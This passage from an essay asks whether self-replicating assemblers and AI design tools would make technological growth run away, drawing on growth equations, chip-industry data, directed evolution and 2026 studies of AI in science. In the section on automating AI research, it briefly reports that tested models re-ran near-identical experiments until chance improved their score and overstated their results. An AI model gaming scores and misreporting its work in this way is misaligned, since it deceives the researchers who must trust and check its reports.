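A very small ω is enough. With ω = 0.1, every doubling of output raises *A* by only 7 percent. If we ignore wear and tear, each doubling then takes about 7 percent less time than the last, so if the first takes a year, all later doublings fit into the next fourteen years. In *Data-Driven Automation*, the improvement comes from data that help machines take over more tasks. Factories that learn from experience, as Davidson and Hadshar expected, could have a similar effect.

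Hanson answered this kind of argument in the same 1998 comment. He agreed that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, but said this would have been happening for thousands of years. A jump in output would then move the world further along its existing growth curve without making the curve steeper. His answer works if assemblers leave the process of invention roughly unchanged, which depends on where new ideas come from.

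### Where better machines come from

Economists often describe the growth of ideas with an equation like this one:

growth rate of *A* = *cR*/*A*^β

*A* now stands for the quality of technology, which sets how much a machine can produce. *R* is the amount of research people do, *c* is a constant, and β measures how much harder technology becomes to improve as it advances. If β is 1 and a group of researchers can improve technology by 2 percent this year, the same group will improve it by only 1 percent a year once it is twice as good.

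This equation does not include the stock of machines, *K*. If *R* means hours of human thought, having a thousand times as many nanofactories would give the world more copies of existing machines but would not change the growth of ideas. This is the simplest reason why machines that copy themselves need not speed up invention.

But research also uses machines. Hal Finney made a similar point in the 1998 email discussion, writing that computers could run larger, more detailed and more realistic simulations than a human mind can. Hanson replied that if growth depended on total computing power, and computers kept improving at their current rate, the economy might double every two years, but he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He assumed a fixed rate of improvement, though, and assemblers might change that rate by making both computers and laboratories very cheap.

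We can put laboratories into the equation by writing

*R* = *E*ᵇ*H*¹⁻ᵇ

where *E* is the amount of research equipment, including computers, *H* is the number of researchers and *b* measures how much equipment helps. With *b* = 0.3, a thousand times as much equipment makes the same researchers about eight times as productive. If the equipment then stops growing, this is a burst of invention that fades. With β = 1, the pace of improvement is back to its old level once technology is eight times better.

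If the equipment keeps growing, however, technological progress accelerates. Suppose machines do all the production, as in the *AK* economy, and the amount of research equipment rises in step with the stock of machines, while the number of human researchers stays fixed. With the same values of *b* and β, and ignoring wear and tear, the level of technology, *A*, eventually doubles every time the stock of machines grows about a hundredfold. Each doubling of *A* also doubles the speed at which machines multiply, so the next hundredfold expansion takes half as long.

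Change runs away in this example even though nobody in it is more intelligent than a person today. If the number of machines initially doubles in a year, the first doubling of technology takes about five years, the second takes about two and a half, and all the remaining doublings together take about as long as the second. Mathematically, everything becomes infinite in less than ten years.

The Earth's limited energy supply would halt this growth early. If the machines' total energy use starts at today's level and each machine keeps using the same amount, after about seven years they would need all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. By then, technology would have grown almost fourfold. More efficient designs would allow further growth, but the example shows that runaway growth driven by adding equipment can use up the available energy before it produces much new technology.

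The calculation also assumes that more equipment can make up for a shortage of people without limit, so that a fixed group of scientists with a million times as many laboratories is 63 times as productive. That is doubtful if people have to choose the experiments and understand the results. A chemist may learn much faster with ten laboratories than with one, but could not read all the reports from ten thousand. Once scientists can't keep up with the results, extra equipment adds nothing to *R*, and the growth of ideas slows down again even though the factories keep copying themselves. Sustaining that growth would require software that could decide what to try next.

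## How much intelligence does the design work need?

Deciding what to try next is only part of design, and machines have done some of the other parts for decades. Bostrom and Vinge expected human designers to determine the pace of technological change once assemblers made production cheap. Nobody can test this with assemblers yet, but some industries already spend far more effort working out what to make than making it. Living things also show what design can achieve without intelligence.

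### Where copying is already free

Software is the industry closest to the world that assemblers would create, because it has had cheap production and rapid prototyping for half a century. A company can copy a finished program a million times for almost nothing, and its programmers can usually build and run a new version within hours.

Finished software can reach a billion customers in a few days, but the world now employs tens of millions of people to write it. Large software projects often run years late, even though they don't have to wait for a factory.

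Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers have to learn the work and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people who might need to communicate, and a team of a hundred contains 4,950. In a later essay, Brooks distinguished accidental difficulties, such as a slow computer or an awkward programming language, from the essential difficulty of deciding exactly what a complicated program must do. Better tools had already removed many of the accidental difficulties, so he expected no single new tool to make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

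Assemblers would remove many of the accidental difficulties from hardware. The essential difficulty is probably smaller for a pump than for a payroll system, because a pump depends on fixed physical laws rather than changing tax rules. But a machine with a billion moving parts and its own control program would still have a lot of essential difficulty.

The history of software is fairly good evidence that free copying alone does not make progress run away. It is much weaker evidence for Vinge's prediction that progress would level off, because software has kept improving. The last few years are also a poor test of what people can do without AI. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) completely changed coding in the year before July 2026.

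### Eighteen times as many researchers

Unlike software, microchips have a long record of measurable improvement. Chip density kept doubling, as Moore's law describes, for more than four decades from 1971. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated that this took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The result depends on whose research is counted. Their most conservative measure gives an eightfold rise, and counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives a 352-fold rise.

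Density doubled about 21 or 22 times in those years. If the 18-fold rise was spread evenly, each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. (In the earlier equation for the growth of ideas, β would be about 0.2.) The last doubling would have taken the industry's 1971 workforce 36 years instead of two.

Doublings are the right unit here because runaway change is about whether doubling times shrink. A *Must-Read* post from the think tank Equitable Growth objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as the original, so the next doubling adds far more than the first one did, and it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. This is a reasonable complaint about the phrase "harder to find".

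The chip industry also had feedback that might have caused runaway change, because engineers used each generation of chips to run the software that helped them design the next. The growing difficulty of improving chips still outweighed this help, though by less than in some other fields. American corn yields, for example, roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while Bloom and colleagues found that research on better corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009.

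### Reusable parts and better tools

Much of the rise in density came from better manufacturing, so those figures reflect invention in general more than product design. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2011), the chip industry's joint planning document, considered design separately and described its cost as the greatest threat to further progress. Making a chip took a roughly predictable number of weeks, while designing and checking one took months or years, and companies could not predict how long. Factories could already put more transistors on a chip than designers could use well.

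This was a small version of the situation Bostrom and Vinge imagined, and designers coped with it surprisingly well. In 1990, an average designer could complete about 4,000 logic gates a year, each a small circuit of about four transistors. By 2009, an average designer could complete 1.2 million. A typical chip for a portable device in 2011 had 48.9 million gates, which would have taken more than 12,000 designer-years at the 1990 rate but took about 41 at the 2009 rate. ITRS estimated that designing its hardware cost $25.7 million, and would have cost about $7.7 billion without the improvements in design methods. Nobody would have paid that much, so companies would have made simpler chips instead.

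The 300-fold total is the product of several improvements that ITRS lists. Reusing blocks that had already been designed and tested made designers about 18 times as productive. Filling chips with many identical processors doubled their productivity, and better software, training and working methods increased it about eightfold again. Reuse therefore helped more than automation did. Engineers with assemblers could build up a library of tested parts in the same way, without needing to be more intelligent than a good engineer today.

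These gains still did not keep up with manufacturing. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (Kahng, Lee and Li, 2016) reported that since 2007 each manufacturing generation had made it possible to double density, but leading products had increased it only 1.6 times. Over five generations, that is about a tenfold gain instead of a 32-fold one. The paper also compared releases of a leading layout program on a few small designs. Layouts from the 2010 version used 13 percent more wire and 9 percent more power than those from the 2015 version, a useful but modest gain for five years of work on the software.

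Usefulness may grow even more slowly. ITRS mentions a notorious rule in consumer electronics that a product's value to its users rises only linearly while its transistor count rises exponentially. Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint is very similar, but is about computing power instead of transistors.

Mistakes are also becoming harder to avoid. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5 percent of those surveyed about custom chips said that the first version from the factory had worked, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, the figure used to be around 30 percent. Siemens EDA also found that checking the design now takes about half of a project's time and that most projects are behind schedule. With assemblers, a failed first version would be a much smaller setback because a corrected chip could be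 ready the same day, but engineers would still have to find out what was wrong with the first one.

### Design without a designer

Evolution has no intelligence, yet it slowly produced every self-copying molecular machine that exists today. The Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and the oldest widely accepted traces of cells are about 3.5 billion years old. Animals appeared nearly three billion years after those cells.

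Evolution involved an enormous number of trials. In 2023, Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated that between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived. A million tonnes of Drexler's assemblers, each building a new billion-atom machine every 1,000 seconds, would produce about 1.6 × 10³⁰ machines a year, roughly the number of new cells the world's microbes produce in a year. Building them would take more than five times the power humanity uses now. At that rate, 10⁴⁰ trials would take about six billion years.

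A deliberate search should need far fewer trials than evolution did. Evolution had no goal, and most of those cells were nearly identical to their parents. People who know what they want can test for it directly and breed only from the best. The chemist Frances Arnold won a Nobel Prize for doing this with enzymes. In her method, directed evolution, researchers make random changes to a gene, use bacteria to produce the altered enzymes, test them, and repeat the process with the genes for the best ones.

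In 1993, Arnold and a colleague used directed evolution on an enzyme that normally works in water. After a few rounds, they had a version with ten changes that worked 256 times as well as the original in a strong organic solvent. Nobody could have predicted the combined effect of those changes. In 2016, her group evolved an enzyme that joins carbon to silicon, a bond that no known living thing makes. Both results are encouraging for molecular engineering because the researchers didn't have to understand why the changes worked.

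But directed evolution needs a starting enzyme that already does the job a little. Starting from nothing is much harder. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about six trillion random proteins for ones that stick to ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, and estimated that about one in 10¹¹ could do it. If a device needed two such parts and neither was useful alone, a random search would have to try about 10²² pairs.

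The method also needs a quick test. Researchers can screen thousands of enzymes in a week, but they can't do the same with heart valves in patients. Selection improves whatever the test measures, so a valve selected only for strength might damage blood cells. Vinge thought people would eventually accept designs they couldn't fully predict, even in systems that lives depended on, if the systems were large and complex enough. He pointed out that people had trusted their lives to animals before. However, people had thousands of years of experience with dogs and horses, which they would not have with new designs.

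### How AI designs do in the laboratory

Modern design software produces working designs much more often than random mutation does. The clearest progress is in designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. In 2022, David Baker's group tested between 15,000 and 100,000 designs for each target, and for most targets well under 1 percent worked. A year later, the group used RFdiffusion, a neural network trained on known proteins, to make about 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19 percent worked. With BindCraft, which another team published in 2025, between 10 and 100 percent of designs worked, depending on the target.

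A laboratory that once needed thousands of trials to find a protein that binds to a target may now need ten. RFdiffusion, the software that made this possible, is narrow and cannot explain what the protein is for or plan a clinical trial. This is therefore automated engineering of the kind Drexler expected, though only for one type of component. Binding is also the easiest part of the job to test.

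Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80 to 90 percent of drug molecules discovered with AI had passed the first stage of human trials, which mainly checks safety. This was well above the industry's usual rate. In the harder second stage, which checks whether the drug helps patients, only about 40 percent passed, close to the usual rate. Few molecules had been tested, but the pattern makes sense. Software can design a molecule that blocks a target safely, but a better molecule won't help patients if blocking that target doesn't treat the disease.

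Materials scientists have predicted far more new materials than they have tested. Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that a neural network had found about 380,000 new crystals that ought to be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the network's predicted structures. The same year, researchers at Berkeley reported that an automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products. Outside chemists who checked the results concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. The robots had worked as intended, but the software had misidentified the products. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than in the predicted ones.

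Other experiments are harder to automate. Peter Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes the Stanford data scientist James Zou, who says that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive. Assemblers might solve the cost problem, but they would not speed up experiments that have to wait for mice to age.

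In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Peter Hall notes that the participants came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. We also can't tell from a backlog whether the hypotheses in it are any good.

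Finney (1998) foresaw something like this in the email discussion of Vinge's essay, writing that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there had always been many more ideas than people could put into practice. If he was right, a machine that only produced more ideas would not speed up progress much.

In the scenarios in Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), present AI abilities roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and AI that did every step except the physical ones would raise output by up to 16 times. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, describes laboratory work as the limit in biology and chemistry. If physical work takes a third of a project's time and nothing speeds it up, the project can't go more than three times as fast. Assemblers could shorten some of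 that work by building samples and instruments, so they would be more valuable to researchers with good AI than to those without it.

### Proving theorems and inventing methods

AI has made its most spectacular progress in mathematics, which doesn't require building anything. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Later that year, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Alpöge guided the company's AI, Claude, for much of the work, but reported that Claude was far ahead of him near the end. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day.

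AI has also completed long calculations. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel wanted to see AI do something that was hard because of the amount of computation, not because it needed a mysterious new idea. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how he challenged AI companies to do a very large calculation in particle theory, which Claude completed about a month later.

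These results make it hard to argue that machines can only recombine what people already know. They are less useful for predicting how well AI would do at engineering, because a computer can check a proof with certainty and little computation, so a system can try a million approaches and discard every one that fails. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that in computational fields the whole cycle from idea to test can happen on a computer. In physical fields, checking the AI's answer requires doing the experiment.

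Inventing a better way to train AI falls between the two. The work happens inside computers, but each experiment takes hours and the results vary by chance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two leading models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

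Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated the results, so someone would have to check all of their work. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still fell short, so coming up with the method was not the only difficulty.

This comparison was demanding because Owen and Bye chose a method that had worked well enough to publish, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have found anything as good. It also covered only one task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI research needs are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. In a small trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to speed up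 a training program as much as people using an older model did in eight.

### Better than people at some things

When Bostrom and Vinge were writing, it seemed natural to ask whether people or a superintelligence would design what assemblers built. The AI systems of 2026 are a third possibility, and they can answer questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for a century. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. These models are therefore not superintelligent by the usual definition, which requires being much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

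Drexler expected software that could design machines to be easier to develop than software that could hold a conversation. Today's leading AI models don't fit this older idea of automated engineering very well. They converse fluently and know something about nearly every field, but they are unreliable at some jobs that a competent engineer does every week.

Damien Sullivan argued in the 1998 discussion that companies were already superhuman designers, since they can build airliners that no one person fully understands. If companies count as superhuman, superhuman intelligence has designed most complicated things for a century, and "without superhuman intelligence" excludes nearly all of modern industry. It seems more useful to ask which parts of the work machines can do and whether the remaining parts slow the whole process.

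Designing a device that travels through the arteries and removes fatty deposits involves deciding how long it should stay in the body, what it should do if it meets a clot, and which risks are acceptable. These decisions need general ability, because they draw on medicine, engineering, law and what patients want. People still do much of this kind of work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists using ChatGPT often asked it to suggest directions for research, but typically supplied the specific question themselves. Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, describes a similar case, in which a physicist used Claude to apply one set of calculations across many fields. The connections Claude found were often correct but uninteresting until experts in those fields steered it towards questions they cared about.

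Shaping the device's gripper is mostly a search problem. The designers can say what they want, a simulation or a quick laboratory test can score each attempt, and small changes usually make small differences to the score. Narrow software already does this well for proteins and chip layouts, and it doesn't need any knowledge of anatomy. Fitting hundreds of parts together is harder to classify. A program can check every requirement on a list, but many failures come from requirements that nobody thought to write down, and noticing those takes broad knowledge of how things go wrong.

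### What thinking can't replace

Some of the work is finding out how the world behaves. Suppose the device occasionally causes clots, and a thousand explanations fit everything doctors have observed. Thinking harder cannot identify the right one, so the team has to run experiments. If each experiment takes a month, a team that tests the explanations one at a time will need about 500 months on average, or 42 years. A cleverer team designs each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations, and finishes in ten months. A team with assemblers might build a thousand sets of apparatus, test every explanation at once and finish in one month.

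Intelligence and cheap equipment can therefore partly replace each other. A superintelligence might do better than the clever team by seeing that most of the explanations were very unlikely. But if clots take a month to form, an experiment to find the answer will take at least a month, even with a superintelligence or the assemblers.

Simulation can replace an experiment when people know the relevant rules and have enough computing power to apply them. It cannot include effects that nobody knows about, and this limits design-ahead too. The limit matters most for medical devices, because biologists are still discovering how living bodies work.

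These delays matter least for computers. Engineers know the physics of computer parts well, can simulate most of a design, and can test a finished processor in minutes. Human engineers with assemblers and strong but narrow design software might improve computers very quickly while new medicines still took years.

Whether those improvements would run away depends on how much each improvement in computers speeds up the design of the next. In the chip industry, each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the last, even with the help engineers got from existing computers. If the number of engineers stayed fixed and better design software made them an extra 14 percent more productive with every doubling, the doubling time would stay the same. If it made them 30 percent more productive, each doubling would take about 12 percent less time than the last, and growth would keep accelerating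 until computing power reached a physical limit or the software stopped improving.
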